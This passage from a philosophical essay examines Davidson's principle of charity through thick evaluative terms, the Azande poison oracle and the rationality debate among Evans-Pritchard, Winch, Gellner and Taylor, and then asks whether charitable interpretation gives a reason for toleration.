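She could interpret the sentence as "Oru has violently avenged an insult to his family". This would make the islanders right, but it would leave out the praise, and she would not understand why they tell their sons to be torvan. She could instead interpret it as "Oru has violently avenged an insult to his family, and that was admirable". This seems to be what they mean, but by her standards it is false, and so is every other sentence in which they call a man torvan. If the language has enough words like this, the correct interpretation will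 make a great many of the islanders' sentences false. Sreenivasan concluded that nobody who followed Davidson's rules could interpret such a language.

Davidson might respond that these words have no meaning if no interpreter can make sense of them by his rules. Sreenivasan argued that Davidson's own theory doesn't allow this response. Davidson asks an interpreter for T-sentences, and she can give a correct one for "Oru is torvan" while believing the sentence is false, just as she can for "Gras ist weiss". So the islanders' words have meaning, and she can understand their outlook without finding it true.

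A Davidsonian could ask how the interpreter discovered that "torvan" was a word of praise. Perhaps she saw that the islanders give torvan men the best food and want their children to be like these men. But she could recognise this as honouring someone only because she already knew that the islanders liked good food and wanted their children to do well, as she would. Her interpretation also depends on the islanders mostly being right about who belongs to which family and whose arm is broken. Davidson's principle allows for errors that she can explain, and she may be able to explain this one if the island has no courts and a family that ignores insults soon loses its cattle.

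This reply saves Davidson's principle but not Hurley's conclusion. Charity applies to everything the islanders believe and want, and they can be right about most of it and still be wrong about honour.

Hurley's defenders might say instead that nobody can neatly separate a thick term's description from its evaluation. John McDowell doubted that an outsider could predict how people would apply such a word to new cases without trying to make sense of what they admire. For instance, our interpreter might not know whether a man who answered an insult with a humiliating song counts as torvan. This is a reasonable worry about translating "torvan" as a description with some praise added. But McDowell thought the outsider could follow the word without sharing the admiration, so his point doesn't support Hurley either.

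### Do shared criteria settle disputes?

Lillehammer accepts Davidson's account of the mind for the sake of argument and asks how much it shows about values. He mainly disputes the fourth step of the argument, that shared criteria determine who is right.

Sometimes people can't apply the criteria without making another value judgment. Two people may agree that it is right to pay someone a compliment if it will do him good, and know exactly how he will react, but disagree about whether that reaction is good for him. The criteria may also fail to cover new cases. Davidson accepted this and said that very difficult or unusual moral problems may have no clear answer. But as Lillehammer points out, questions about abortion and income tax are difficult without being unusual, and people regularly have to decide them.

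People can also disagree about the criteria themselves. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban all say they believe in justice. Davidson might say that if they apply the word by different criteria, they have different concepts and are not really disagreeing about what is just. But a socialist and a libertarian in the same country would still have to settle on a tax system and decide which concept of justice should guide it. That is also a question about values, and knowing more facts may not answer it.

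Pascal Engel raises a related objection in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017). Davidson needs shared criteria to explain why enlightened values would converge. Engel thinks it would be circular to say that people must have such criteria because convergence requires them.

Lillehammer concludes that Davidson has shown at most that people would converge on a limited range of basic values. The best candidates for these values are standards of rationality, such as avoiding contradictions, taking suitable means to one's ends and considering all the available evidence. Davidson says in "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values" that fairness, justice and social welfare have no special role in working out what other people want. If so, it's hard to see how the need to understand people could settle what is fair.

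### Rain and chess

Other critics doubt that Davidson's argument about belief applies to desire. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, explains that an interpreter can match people's plainest beliefs with what is going on around them, but can't do this with their wants, because people usually want things they don't yet have. Someone in a drought, for example, wants rain because there isn't any. The interpreter has to work out which wants would make sense of people's actions, given their beliefs, and she need not share those wants.

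Engel adds that we can infer less about a person's other attitudes from what she wants than from what she believes. If she believes that a cloud is passing over the sun, we can infer that she believes opaque things can block light, but if she wants an ice cream, we can't infer that she wants a strawberry one.

Robert Myers offered a way round this problem in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), which he wrote with Claudine Verheggen. He applied the triangulation argument to normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what counts in favour of doing something. If these really are beliefs, the reasons for thinking that people's beliefs are mostly true should apply to them too.

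The obvious objection comes from a view that philosophers trace to Hume, on which a judgment like "It would be good to help her" only expresses a desire. To answer it, Myers argued that our desires as a whole tend to respond to our normative beliefs. He gave the example of a chess player who wants to win but has no inclination to unnerve his opponents, even though he knows it would help. Myers thought the best explanation was that the player believes he has reason to develop his skill, and sees that winning by unnerving people wouldn't develop it.

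Ludwig replies that decision theory can explain this. Suppose that getting better at chess is worth 10 to the player and winning a game is worth 4. If he plays fairly, he has an 80 per cent chance of improving and a 40 per cent chance of winning, for an expected value of 9.6. If he unnerves his opponent, he has a 10 per cent chance of improving and a 90 per cent chance of winning, for an expected value of 4.6. He will play fairly because he cares more about improving, and we don't need to suppose that he also believes improving is good. Ludwig also quotes a 1978 essay in which Davidson wrote that someone who honestly says "It is desirable that I stop smoking" has some inclination to stop. Ludwig takes this to show that Davidson thought value judgments expressed desires.

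Myers accepts that followers of Hume can redescribe his examples, and he rests his case on how much his account as a whole would explain. But Ludwig doubts that we would have to share many normative beliefs, even if Myers is right about desires. We often judge an act wrong by applying a principle to what we observe. We see the pin and the harm, and judge that sticking pins in people is wrong because it harms them. An interpreter could recognise a people's word for "wrong" by how it guides their behaviour, while finding that they apply it according to quite different principles.

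### An island of sociopaths

Ludwig also imagines a group of sociopaths who settle on an island and run it on sociopathic principles. Their children are sociopaths too, and have little use for many of our moral concepts. Over the generations, they lose most of the words for them. Ludwig thinks we could interpret them without great difficulty when we met them again. We would share their standards for weighing evidence and looking after their own interests, but not much else.

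This convincingly answers anyone who thinks that understanding people requires sharing their morality. But it doesn't show that we could understand people who shared none of our values. Ludwig's islanders would presumably still want food and shelter, and try to avoid pain, and we would rely on this to work out what they were doing.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discussed a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he wants it for no further purpose and can't say what is desirable about having it, we may wonder whether he really wants it. Lillehammer thinks Davidson's account can allow a strange desire like this if the man's other attitudes are coherent and he generally responds to the world as we would expect. But if all his supposed desires were this strange, we could hardly tell what he was trying to do, or whether he was trying to do anything.

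Another of Anscombe's examples is a Nazi who is about to die and thinks it fitting to spend his last hour killing Jews. We can understand him to some extent because we know what it is like to want our last acts to express our loyalties. Some of his beliefs about Jews are false, and correcting them might change his mind. But he might know all the facts and still want to kill Jews. Davidson would then have to say that the man was confused or that we had misinterpreted him. It seems much more likely that we have understood him and that his values are monstrous.

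Cruelty may even depend on a good deal of agreement. A man who enjoys frightening his neighbour has to know what frightens her and that she hates it. An interpreter has to agree with him about these things to see that he is being cruel, but doesn't have to see anything good in the cruelty.

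## Does charitable interpretation respect foreign beliefs or replace them with our own?

Anthropologists were arguing about how to understand people whose beliefs they rejected well before Davidson wrote about charity. Their standard case comes from the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived for long periods among the Azande of southern Sudan between 1926 and 1930 and published *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* in 1937. ("Azande" is the plural, and "Zande" the singular and the adjective.)

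### Termites, chickens and witches

The Azande believed that witchcraft lay behind most serious misfortunes. Evans-Pritchard's best-known example is a granary that collapses on the people sitting in its shade. The Azande knew that termites eat the posts of granaries and that people sit underneath to escape the heat. They cited witchcraft to explain why this granary fell just when these people were under it.

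A man who wanted to know who was bewitching him could consult the poison oracle. He named a suspect, and an assistant gave a chicken some poison and told the poison to kill the bird if the suspect was guilty. They then poisoned a second chicken and told the poison to spare the bird if the suspect was guilty. The verdict stood only if one bird died and the other lived.

If the question has no effect on the poison and each bird has an even chance of dying, the oracle will contradict itself in half of all consultations, because both birds will die or both will live. If the chance of dying is not even, the oracle will contradict itself more often. The Azande noticed such failures and blamed them on the wrong kind of poison, a broken taboo or interference by a witch. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's remark that when experience contradicted one mystical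 notion, the Azande explained the contradiction by appealing to another.

The Azande believed that witchcraft was a substance in a witch's belly, and relatives could cut open a dead man to look for it. Evans-Pritchard thought they were finding food passing through the small intestine. The Azande also believed that a man inherited witchcraft from his father, and the men of a Zande clan all descend from one ancestor through the male line. A single autopsy should therefore show whether all the men in a clan were witches or none were. If every clan had a few mixed results, they would imply both that all Zande men were witches and that none were.

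Lukes (1967), in *Some problems about rationality*, quotes Evans-Pritchard's comment that the Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. They had "no theoretical interest in the subject", and nothing they did about witchcraft made them confront the problem. A man asked the oracle whether a particular person was bewitching him at that moment, so he had no need to ask about a whole clan. In practice, people suspected only a known witch's close relatives. They also thought witchcraft could stay "cool" in someone's belly and never hurt anybody. If the evidence against a man was overwhelming, his relatives might say he was illegitimate and so not one of them.

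### Bad science or something else?

One could interpret all this as false science. The Victorian anthropologists Edward Tylor and James Frazer thought that magicians observed and reasoned much as scientists do, but mistook a likeness between things for a causal connection. On this reading, witchcraft is a mistaken theory of misfortune, the oracle is a faulty instrument, and the autopsies refute the theory.

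Robin Horton offered a more sympathetic version in 1967. He compared African religious systems to scientific models, because people use both to look for regularity beneath apparent disorder. A diviner who blames a spirit for an illness usually goes on to identify the quarrel or jealousy that prompted the spirit to act, and Horton thought such quarrels often do make people ill. He thought the main difference was that traditional thinkers knew of no alternatives to their theories, so they found doubt more threatening.

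This reading explains why the Azande acted on the oracle's answers. It also fits Evans-Pritchard's conclusion that "Witches, as Azande conceive them, cannot exist." But it makes their lack of interest in the contradiction look like negligence.

The British philosopher Peter Winch thought the mistake was Evans-Pritchard's. In "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), Winch argued that what counts as real depends on the language in which people raise the question. Believers don't settle whether God is real by experiment, and he thought it was just as wrong to judge witchcraft by science. In his view, the Azande weren't using their ideas about witchcraft to build a theory of the world, so a European who pressed those ideas to a contradiction had misunderstood them. Similarly, a host who says "My house is your house" doesn't contradict himself by still owning the house.

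As Lukes explains in *Synopsis of Winch*, Winch suggested that Zande rites might "express an attitude to contingencies", allowing people to acknowledge that much of life was beyond their control and to deal with the resentments that follow a misfortune. Winch denied that this made truth a matter of what anyone cares to say, and thought that people's ideas must be open to checking against something independent of them. But since we have no category like Zande magic, he wanted us to extend our idea of what makes sense rather than force the rites into our own division between science and non-science.

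In his 1967 paper, Lukes replied that some standards can't vary from one society to another. If a people didn't distinguish truth from falsehood, or didn't see that a statement rules out its denial, we would have no grounds for saying they had a language. He allowed that other standards depend on context, such as what counts as a good reason for a religious belief.

The poison oracle supports Lukes. The Azande threw out a verdict when tests on two chickens gave contradictory results, so they evidently did not accept that a man could be both guilty and not guilty. The second test is also a problem for Winch, because people who only wanted to express an attitude to misfortune would hardly need to check the answer. Winch could say that the check was part of the rite, but the Azande also asked the oracle whether to marry or travel, and then acted on the answer.

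### What would Davidson's interpreter say?

An interpreter who followed Davidson would start with words like "chicken", "father" and "belly", which she could match with things that she and the Azande could both see. She would need to understand such words before she could interpret *mangu*, which Evans-Pritchard translated as "witchcraft".

The interpreter might first translate *mangu* as "resentment". The Azande would then be right that it comes with jealousy, but they also say it can be found by cutting open a body. She might next try "food in the small intestine", which would make them right about what they find at autopsies, but would have them believe that the food in one man's intestine can kill his neighbour. If *mangu* means a substance in the belly that lets its owner harm people from a distance, much of what the Azande say about it is false, but she can see why they say it. Their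 elders taught them about witches, and they kept identifying witches by consulting the oracle. She will therefore probably choose this reading, which makes the Azande right about chickens and fathers but wrong about witches. Davidson's charity thus puts her closer to Evans-Pritchard than to Winch.

The contradiction would lead her to recheck her translation of the sentence as "A witch's sons are all witches". Perhaps it means only that all the sons have the substance, which may stay cool for life. Then a positive autopsy would not make the whole clan dangerous. But a negative autopsy would still be a problem, since one brother would have the substance and another would not. She could accept that inconsistency, because Davidson's principle doesn't require her to remove every one, especially one that doesn't affect what people do.

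The principle of humanity, which tells the interpreter to attribute to people what she would believe in their place, leads to much the same interpretation. Evans-Pritchard came close to trying this. He kept a supply of the poison, let the oracle guide his household, and found this as satisfactory a way of running his affairs as any other he knew. Someone who had grown up with the oracle, and whose elders could explain all its failures, would very likely believe in it. Such a person probably wouldn't worry about the autopsies either, since most of us never work out the consequences of beliefs that give us no trouble.

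### Gellner and the uses of absurdity

Before Davidson had published anything on radical interpretation, the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner complained in "Concepts and Society" (1962) that his colleagues had become too generous. One of his targets was Evans-Pritchard's later work on the Nuer, another people of southern Sudan, who say that twins are birds. Evans-Pritchard explained that this is not a contradiction because the Nuer associate both twins and birds with Spirit.

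In a passage that Lukes quotes, Gellner objects that anthropologists who practice "all-embracing logical charity" of this kind may think they have discovered that no society holds absurd beliefs, when their method ruled out finding any. He adds that this blinds them to "the social role of absurdity".

Gellner illustrated his point with an invented word. Suppose a society calls people "boble" if they are brave and generous, and also calls anyone of a certain rank "boble", whatever their character. The confusion benefits people of that rank, who enjoy the prestige of the virtues without having to practise them. A charitable anthropologist might decide that "boble" simply has two meanings. Each use would then be sensible, but the anthropologist would miss how the word helps the people in charge.

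Some Zande practices invite the same suspicion. Commoners did not accuse members of the ruling clan of witchcraft, a prince's oracle gave the final verdict in legal disputes, and men kept women from using the poison oracle. An anthropologist could show how each practice made sense within Zande thought without ever asking whom it served. According to *Witchcraft and selfcraft*, the anthropologist Max Gluckman often said that Evans-Pritchard had not satisfactorily related Zande thought to Zande social organisation.

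Gellner's complaint is partly true of Davidson, who also guarantees something before anyone has done fieldwork. He guarantees that people are right about a great deal, but not that every one of their doctrines makes sense. "No prince is a witch" can still turn out to be false, absurd and useful to princes. Nor does Davidson's principle oblige an interpreter to give "boble" two meanings. If people know only a man's rank and argue that he must be brave because he is boble, they are treating "boble" as one word with one meaning. Giving it two would only turn their confusion into a plain mistake in reasoning. But an interpreter will find this out only if she pays attention to how people argue, and she may stop too soon if she is pleased to have made everyone consistent.

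Gellner was willing to judge other societies by the standards of Western science. Hall (2022), in *The Philosopher of Anthropology*, attributes to him the view that anthropology can work only on the basis of Western scientific knowledge, and agrees with it. But Macfarlane (1996), in *Ernest Gellner*, recalls that during the controversy over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, Gellner defended Islam against Western intellectuals who demanded absolute freedom of speech, and argued against judging one society by the standards of another.

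### Is charity a kind of imperialism?

Other critics worry that charity gives the interpreter's standards too much authority. If she can understand foreigners only by finding that they mostly agree with her, she seems to turn them into copies of herself. Dresner discusses this as the charge of intellectual imperialism. Defenders of charity might feel that they can't avoid this charge, because people also bring it against those who call the Azande irrational. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes the rationalist as trapped between relativism about logic and "the imperialists' attributions of irrationality".

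Dresner offers three replies on Davidson's behalf. One is that the agreement Davidson requires is mostly about mundane matters, which leaves people free to disagree about metaphysics and ethics. Evans-Pritchard and a Zande neighbour could agree that a granary had fallen, whom it had hurt and what termites do to wood, and still disagree about witches. *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) argues that failing to recognise the secular side of societies like that of the Azande has distorted work in the philosophy of religion. Dresner also points out that individuals communicate, not cultures. The Azande did not all think alike, and many told Evans-Pritchard that most witch-doctors were frauds.

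This reply needs some adjustment, because witchcraft was mundane to the Azande, who mentioned it every day and were more often annoyed than awed by it. The agreement has to be about what anybody present can see, whether or not it is important. At an autopsy, Evans-Pritchard and his neighbour could have agreed that there was something dark in the dead man's intestine, though only the neighbour would have believed that it could kill. That would be enough for them to understand each other, without making the neighbour's beliefs the same as Evans-Pritchard's.

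Dresner's next reply, taken from Robert Wachbroit, is that other people's outlook only has to resemble what the interpreter would think in their place. This is really the principle of humanity, and it lets the Azande's outlook differ from hers as much as their education and experience do. But she still imagines their situation in her own way. If she pictures herself as a Zande weighing the evidence for witches, she has already assumed that belief in witches is a response to evidence, which Winch denied. She can also imagine having their purposes, but she first has to find out what those are, and she can't do that by imagining herself in their place.

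He also argues, following Susan Hurley, that charity guarantees only that understanding is possible. Even if Evans-Pritchard misunderstood the Azande, as Winch believed, Davidson could still be right that someone with enough skill and patience would understand them. This is a good reason not to trust the first translation that seems to work. But it doesn't answer the critics, who object to the standard for successful understanding, however long it takes to meet.

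A better answer is that charity applies in both directions. A Zande who wanted to understand Evans-Pritchard had to find him largely right by Zande standards. Evans-Pritchard recorded the suggestion that perhaps witches do not murder people in Europe, but do among the Azande. The speaker made sense of European disbelief by supposing that Europeans were right about Europe. If each side has to find the other mostly right about everyday things like granaries and chickens, neither has to adopt all of the other's beliefs.

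Dresner concedes that none of this will satisfy a follower of the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. For Levinas, treating someone as a person means acknowledging that she is infinitely beyond one's understanding, so claiming to have largely understood her would be false and perhaps unethical.

But people can also dismiss others by claiming that they are beyond understanding. Lukes quotes Elsdon Best, who wrote in 1904 that Europeans would never understand how the Māori think, because that would mean going back to a time when "we also possessed the mind of primitive man". Best was placing the Māori many centuries behind himself, even though he thought he was also describing a mystery. If he had assumed he could understand them, he would at least have had to listen to their reasons.

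### Letting the Azande change the interpreter

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with Davidson that no human way of life is wholly unintelligible to outsiders. But he thought the principle of charity left out the main danger, which is that we are always tempted to make sense of strangers too quickly, in our own terms. Taylor wanted to keep the idea of different conceptual schemes, which Davidson had rejected, because he thought we need it to notice when our own categories are keeping us from understanding others.

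Taylor took his alternative from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002). In an essay on Gadamer, he contrasted knowing an object with coming to an understanding with a partner in dialogue (Nielsen 2014). A tree has no views for the person studying it to consider, but a partner in dialogue may change how she sees things, including what she hoped to find out. Gadamer called the result a fusion of horizons, in which each side's outlook expands to include something of the other's. Tchir notes in *Reconciliation and the Fusion of Horizons* that this idea inspired Taylor's "languages of perspicuous contrast". These languages describe both another people's life and our own, so that each appears as one human possibility among others.

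Taylor applied this idea to the Azande in "Rationality" (1982). When something terrible happens to us, we ask an engineer or a doctor what caused it, and we turn to a friend or a priest for help in living with it. People who read Zande magic as false science assume that the Azande were trying to explain such events and doing it badly, while Winch risks assuming that they were only trying to live with them. Taylor thought that both readings take for granted a separation between explaining the world and coming to terms with it, which the Azande had never made.

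Taylor's reading avoids the difficulties that the other readings face. It explains both why the Azande wanted correct answers from the oracle and why they didn't treat their ideas about witchcraft as a theory to make consistent.

Interpreting foreign beliefs can also change the interpreter. She may have thought that anyone reasonable keeps causes and consolation apart, and now she sees that her own society learned to do so. She might notice that when a granary falls on someone, she calls it bad luck and doesn't ask the Zande question, "Why him, and why then?" She can notice this without coming to believe in witches. Taylor himself thought modern science had given people a control over nature that other societies could not simply ignore.

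Davidson may have been closer to Gadamer than Taylor's contrast suggests. *Ramberg's hermeneutical reading of Davidson and Rorty* (Midtgarden, 2026) describes Bjørn Ramberg's argument that charity resembles Gadamer's "fore-conception of completeness", the presumption that a text forms a coherent whole and tells the truth. On Ramberg's reading, both philosophers give questions of truth a certain priority over questions of meaning, and Davidson's speakers make meaning together in "a creative social act".

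Ramberg's comparison shows that Davidson's interpreter is free to learn from the people she interprets. But Davidson gives her no particular reason to question her own categories once her translations work. If "witchcraft" lets her predict which sentences about *mangu* the Azande will accept, she has done what he asks, even if her English readers picture the witches of European folklore. Taylor would want her to continue until she could explain how the English word misrepresents *mangu*.

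A dialogue also requires that both sides can answer. In *The Concept of Cultural Translation in British Social Anthropology*, a long critique of Gellner's essay, Asad (1986) points out that the people an anthropologist describes normally can't contest the description, which may even come back to them in translation and affect how they remember their own past. Asad thought anthropologists should worry less about whether to be charitable or critical, and more about how power enters into translation. Ian Jarvie, in a comment published with Hall's essay, replies that an interest in explaining other people's lives could just as well be a way of honouring them.

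Jarvie may be right about the anthropologist's motives, but the inequality remains. Under British rule, the Azande had to live with courts that did not accept the poison oracle's verdicts, while nobody in Britain had to consult the oracle. When people with different outlooks meet on such unequal terms, the weaker side is likely to change its views more than the stronger side does.

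## Does charity give a reason to tolerate beliefs one rejects?

A British official in southern Sudan in the late 1930s could have read Evans-Pritchard, understood the Azande's poison oracle thoroughly, and still been sure that there were no witches. He could also have stopped people from acting on the oracle's verdicts. Understanding the Azande would not necessarily have given him a reason to hold back.

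Davidson didn't argue that charity gives us a reason to tolerate beliefs we reject. Malpas points out in *Davidson's Holism* that Davidson never wrote systematically about the central questions of moral theory. Other philosophers have used his principle to argue that we should listen to our opponents, take account of them and try to make peace with them. Toleration goes further, and most of the arguments for it below are reconstructions from what these philosophers say.

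### Objection, power and restraint

To tolerate something is to object to it, have the power to interfere with it, and deliberately leave it alone, as the official does with the oracle. If he believed in witches, he would have nothing to tolerate. A Zande villager who objected to the British courts did not tolerate them, because he couldn't have closed them.

McKinnon (2003), in *Toleration and the character of pluralism*, adds that the restraint must be a matter of principle. An official who ignores the oracle because he doesn't want to travel is indifferent, not tolerant. McKinnon also distinguishes toleration from repression and official discouragement. English law repressed sex between men by making it a crime until 1967. Section 28, a 1988 law, was official discouragement because it only forbade local councils to promote homosexuality. A tolerant state does neither, but it may still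 do nothing to include the people it tolerates in public life.

Individuals can also go beyond toleration by trying to understand the people they disapprove of, which McKinnon calls engagement. But a person can be tolerant "by simply minding her own business", so toleration doesn't require interpretation. People can also interpret those they don't tolerate, as a secret policeman must do well when he opens a dissident's letters.

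In their introduction to *The culture of toleration in diverse societies*, McKinnon and Castiglione (2003) ask how anyone can have a reason to tolerate something when toleration, by definition, concerns what she has reason to think wrong. One old answer is that nobody is really wrong.

### The argument from relativism

That answer leads to a simple argument for toleration:

1. Practices are right or wrong only by the norms of some society.
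2. No society's norms are more correct than any other's.
3. So no society should interfere with another just because it disapproves of what people do there.

In 1947 the board of the American Anthropological Association made a similar argument to the United Nations, saying that we should respect cultural differences because nobody had found a scientific method for ranking cultures.

The conclusion is itself a norm meant to apply to every society, but by the first premise it applies only to societies that already accept it. An empire whose norms praise conquest does nothing wrong by those norms when it conquers its neighbours. McKinnon and Castiglione make the same objection, and add that moral sceptics of this kind can't say where toleration should stop. A relativist could consistently recommend toleration to people who already value it, but they are not the people who most need a reason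 for it.

Davidson's philosophy also threatens the premises. If we can state other people's norms in our own language, those norms don't belong to a separate conceptual scheme that we can't judge. Malpas says this rejection of relativism applies to ethics too. That seems a little hasty, because a relativist could agree that we can translate every moral judgment the Azande make and still deny that anything determines which of those judgments are correct. To answer the relativist, Davidson needs his separate argument that values are objective, which probably establishes agreement on only a few basic values.

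Still, anyone who accepts Davidson's whole position must give up the relativist argument for toleration. Malpas quotes him as saying that with enough common ground "we can criticize, compare and persuade". That common ground gives the official a basis for criticising the oracle as well as understanding it. A better argument from charity to toleration would have to hold even if the people we tolerate are plainly wrong.

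### Is the disagreement smaller than it looks?

One such argument starts from Davidson's claim that every disagreement occurs against a large background of agreement. We overlook this agreement because nobody argues about it, so we think other people differ from us more than they do. If we noticed how much we share, we would find less to object to.

Dresner discusses the claim that Arabic has no word for "compromise", which people have used to make political points about the Arab–Israeli conflict. Dresner doesn't say whether the claim is true, but argues that it would matter little if it were. An English speaker might need a paragraph instead of a word to explain the idea, but an Arabic speaker could still understand it.

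Clough (2026), in *The Principle of Charity and the Practice of Peace*, looks for shared concerns in American politics. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Clough kept hearing people on both sides say that "half the country is crazy". Each side accused the other of endangering democracy, taking away people's freedoms and harming the most vulnerable. They disagreed about what freedom is and who is most vulnerable, but they were worried about many of the same things.

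Clough also cites a 2023 study by Alia Braley and colleagues, who found that American partisans are willing to subvert democratic norms to the extent that they think their opponents are. When the researchers showed voters how much their opponents actually supported democracy, the voters became less likely to support candidates who broke democratic norms.

Neither Dresner nor Clough presents this as an argument for toleration. The obvious objection is that nobody needs to tolerate a belief she shares. The official and the Azande agree that poison kills chickens, but the official still objects when the Azande blame a man for a death because a chicken died. Agreement can make the remaining difference harder to accept. We find it easier to excuse someone who doesn't realise he is hurting a child than someone who knows it as well as we do.

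A defender can reply that people often refuse to tolerate others because of beliefs those others don't hold, and Braley's findings support this. But the voters in the study became more tolerant because they learned the truth, which happened to be reassuring. If their opponents had been hostile to democracy, an accurate report would probably have made the voters less tolerant. Davidson's principle guarantees that people are right about a great many things, but not that they are right about democracy.

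### Should condemnation wait?

Quine's maxim about silliness and bad translation suggests another argument for tolerance. If a belief seems absurd or wicked, we have probably misunderstood it, so we should not condemn it yet.

Dresner comes close to this in discussing how Israelis explained Palestinian public support for suicide attacks. Some thought Palestinians had an incomprehensible desire to kill Jews or placed little value on human life, while others blamed propaganda, poverty or despair. Dresner does not choose between these explanations, but says Israelis should first look for one that makes the Palestinians' beliefs and values as coherent as possible, and that Palestinians should do the same for Israelis. We have to find people intelligible even to attribute evil intentions to them. Dresner's advice is about interpretation; the idea that we should also refrain from interfering in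 the meantime is a reconstruction.

Clough gives a more everyday example, drawing on Maya Goldenberg's work on parents who hesitate to vaccinate their children. Many of these parents wanted the best medical evidence about whether a vaccine would hurt their own child, and statistics about other children didn't satisfy them. Some also distrusted research that drug companies had paid for. People often call such parents anti-science, but anyone who condemned them for not caring about evidence was condemning a view the parents didn't hold.

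However, this reason for waiting disappears once we understand the belief. A school may know why some parents refuse the measles vaccine, but it still has to decide whether their children can attend during an outbreak. A belief can also turn out to be worse than it seemed, as when a listener learns that a harmless-sounding phrase is a coded insult.

One could reply that we can never be certain we have understood. Interpreters keep revising their readings, and an official who closes a shrine by mistake may be unable to restore what it meant to people. That is a good reason to be careful about irreversible acts, but waiting can also have irreversible results. Before British rule, when the oracles named a man as the witch behind a death, a prince could allow the victim's family to kill him. An official who waited for a better translation of *mangu* before interfering might have let an innocent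 man die.

### Can talk replace force?

If speakers always have common ground, they always have somewhere to start a conversation, and so an alternative to fighting. Clough makes most of this argument explicitly. If we and our opponents each think the other is wrong, a lot is at stake, and violence is unlikely to help, we have to find some way to persuade them. Clough quotes Martin Luther King's remark that violence can murder a liar but can't kill the lie.

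Clough argues that we can't call our opponents' beliefs both unintelligible and false, since we have to know what a belief is before we can say that it is false. People who have given up on talking often say that the other side is impossible to understand, but if they are sure the other side is wrong, they already understand it well enough to start talking.

Following Bjørn Ramberg, Clough accepts that people's habits of thinking and speaking may be too rigid for any attempt at conversation to succeed. But such a failure would come from those people and their circumstances, which might change, and not from a barrier between conceptual schemes.

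The American pragmatist Richard Rorty, who influenced both of them, used Davidson in a similar way. In "Solidarity or Objectivity?" (1985), he wrote that the trouble British colonists and Aboriginal Tasmanians had in communicating differed only in degree from the trouble between Gladstone and Disraeli, two rival Victorian prime ministers. He may have been right, but Gladstone and Disraeli fought elections, while the colonists killed many of the Tasmanians and took their land. Differences in power and institutions seem to explain these different outcomes better than differences in how well people understood each other.

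The French Wars of Religion, fought between Catholics and Protestants from 1562 to 1598, are an even clearer counterexample. The two sides spoke the same language, read many of the same scriptures and accepted the same ancient creeds. Each knew quite well what the other believed about the Mass, which was why many Protestants thought the Mass idolatrous and many Catholics thought the Protestants were blaspheming.

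According to McKinnon, John Rawls thought such wars ended in toleration because of a balance of power and some exhaustion. McKinnon and Castiglione point out that this kind of toleration is unstable, because the reason for it goes away if one side becomes strong enough to win. Something like this happened in France, where the Edict of Nantes gave Protestants limited toleration in 1598. Louis XIV revoked it in 1685, when the Protestants were no longer a military threat.

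Rawls also imagined how a truce could turn into something better, as Dees (1999) recounts in *Establishing Toleration*. People at first accept liberal principles only to end a conflict. Over time they stop dwelling on what divides them and asking whether the principles fit their own idea of a good life. Eventually they value the principles for their own sake. Dees later argues in the book *Trust and Toleration* that toleration is stable only if people maintain trust. Charity can't supply this trust, because we can understand a promise perfectly and still expect the other person to break it.

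A more modest version of the argument is that people can't build trust without talking, and Davidson gives a reason to think that talk is possible. Dresner mentions South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid between 1995 and 1998. Its founders hoped that a shared account of the facts would help people reconcile, though Dresner admits one might have expected it to stir up more hatred. The commission began work after negotiations and an election had already ended apartheid, so it is better evidence that talk can strengthen a peace than that it can replace force.

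Dresner recommends the same approach to the events of 1948, which Israelis remember as their independence and Palestinians as the *Nakba*, when many people lost their homes and their hopes of a state. The two sides could begin by asking, for example, who fled from which villages and who was deported. Agreement about such facts might bring their judgments closer, but it need not. The Israeli historian Benny Morris, whose research Dresner praises, documented many of the expulsions, but said in a 2004 interview that a Jewish state could not have come into being without them.

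Even the modest version's reason for holding back applies only while we are still trying to persuade someone, but a tolerant person also holds back after persuasion has failed.

### From rationality to respect

To interpret people, we have to treat them as largely rational, and perhaps we owe rational beings some respect, including the freedom to live by their own beliefs. Malpas comes closest to making this argument. Malpas holds that people have thoughts only as members of a community of speakers, and that it is therefore irrational to ignore other people's preferences just because they aren't our own. But Malpas adds that we don't have to act on those preferences, and that no substantive moral rules follow.

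Dresner also moves from understanding to morality, hoping that once each side in a conflict sees what the other believes and wants, it will take this into account when it acts.

The weak point is what it means to take account of someone. A blackmailer takes careful account of what his victim believes, what she fears and how much she can pay. He has to treat her as rational, or he couldn't expect his threat to work. But her wishes matter to him only as a means of getting money. We can't accuse him of failing to interpret her.

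The argument therefore needs a moral premise:

1. Anyone whose speech we can interpret is largely rational.
2. We should let rational beings live by their own beliefs unless this harms others.
3. So we should let anyone whose speech we can interpret live by their own beliefs unless this harms others.

Davidson supplies only the first premise. The second, a common liberal principle, provides most of the reason for toleration, since someone who accepts it would probably tolerate her neighbours even if she had never read Davidson.

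But the first premise is still useful, because people who want to withhold toleration often deny it. A colonial governor who agreed with Elsdon Best about the Māori could have accepted the liberal principle but said that it didn't apply to people whose minds were so different from his. If Davidson is right, that excuse fails for anyone whose language the governor's interpreters can speak. This seems to be the most that charity contributes to the case for toleration.

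Liberals also disagree about how far toleration depends on understanding. McKinnon contrasts Rawls with Joseph Raz. Rawls thought that citizens should defend their political proposals with reasons they could expect others to understand and accept, so they have to interpret each other with some care to find out what others believe. Raz based toleration on the value of personal autonomy. He thought that people committed to different ways of life would naturally feel some hostility towards one another, and that we can't expect them to do more than restrain it, which they could do without interpreting each other carefully.

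### Do we owe people charity?

Many people think of charity as something we owe each other, like politeness or a fair hearing. They usually mean argumentative charity or a general willingness to think well of others, both of which we can withhold. A duty to be charitable in these ways might support toleration more directly than Davidson's principle, since someone who gives others the benefit of the doubt will be slower to condemn them.

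In *Interpretation under Oppression*, Flowerree discusses a version of charity that goes back to Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas argued that we injure a man if we think ill of him without sufficient cause, so we should put the best interpretation on whatever is doubtful. He knew this would lead to mistakes, but he thought it worse to punish the innocent than to let the guilty go free. More recently, some philosophers have argued that beliefs themselves can wrong people. In one example, a woman at a club asks a Black member to fetch her coat because she assumes he works there.

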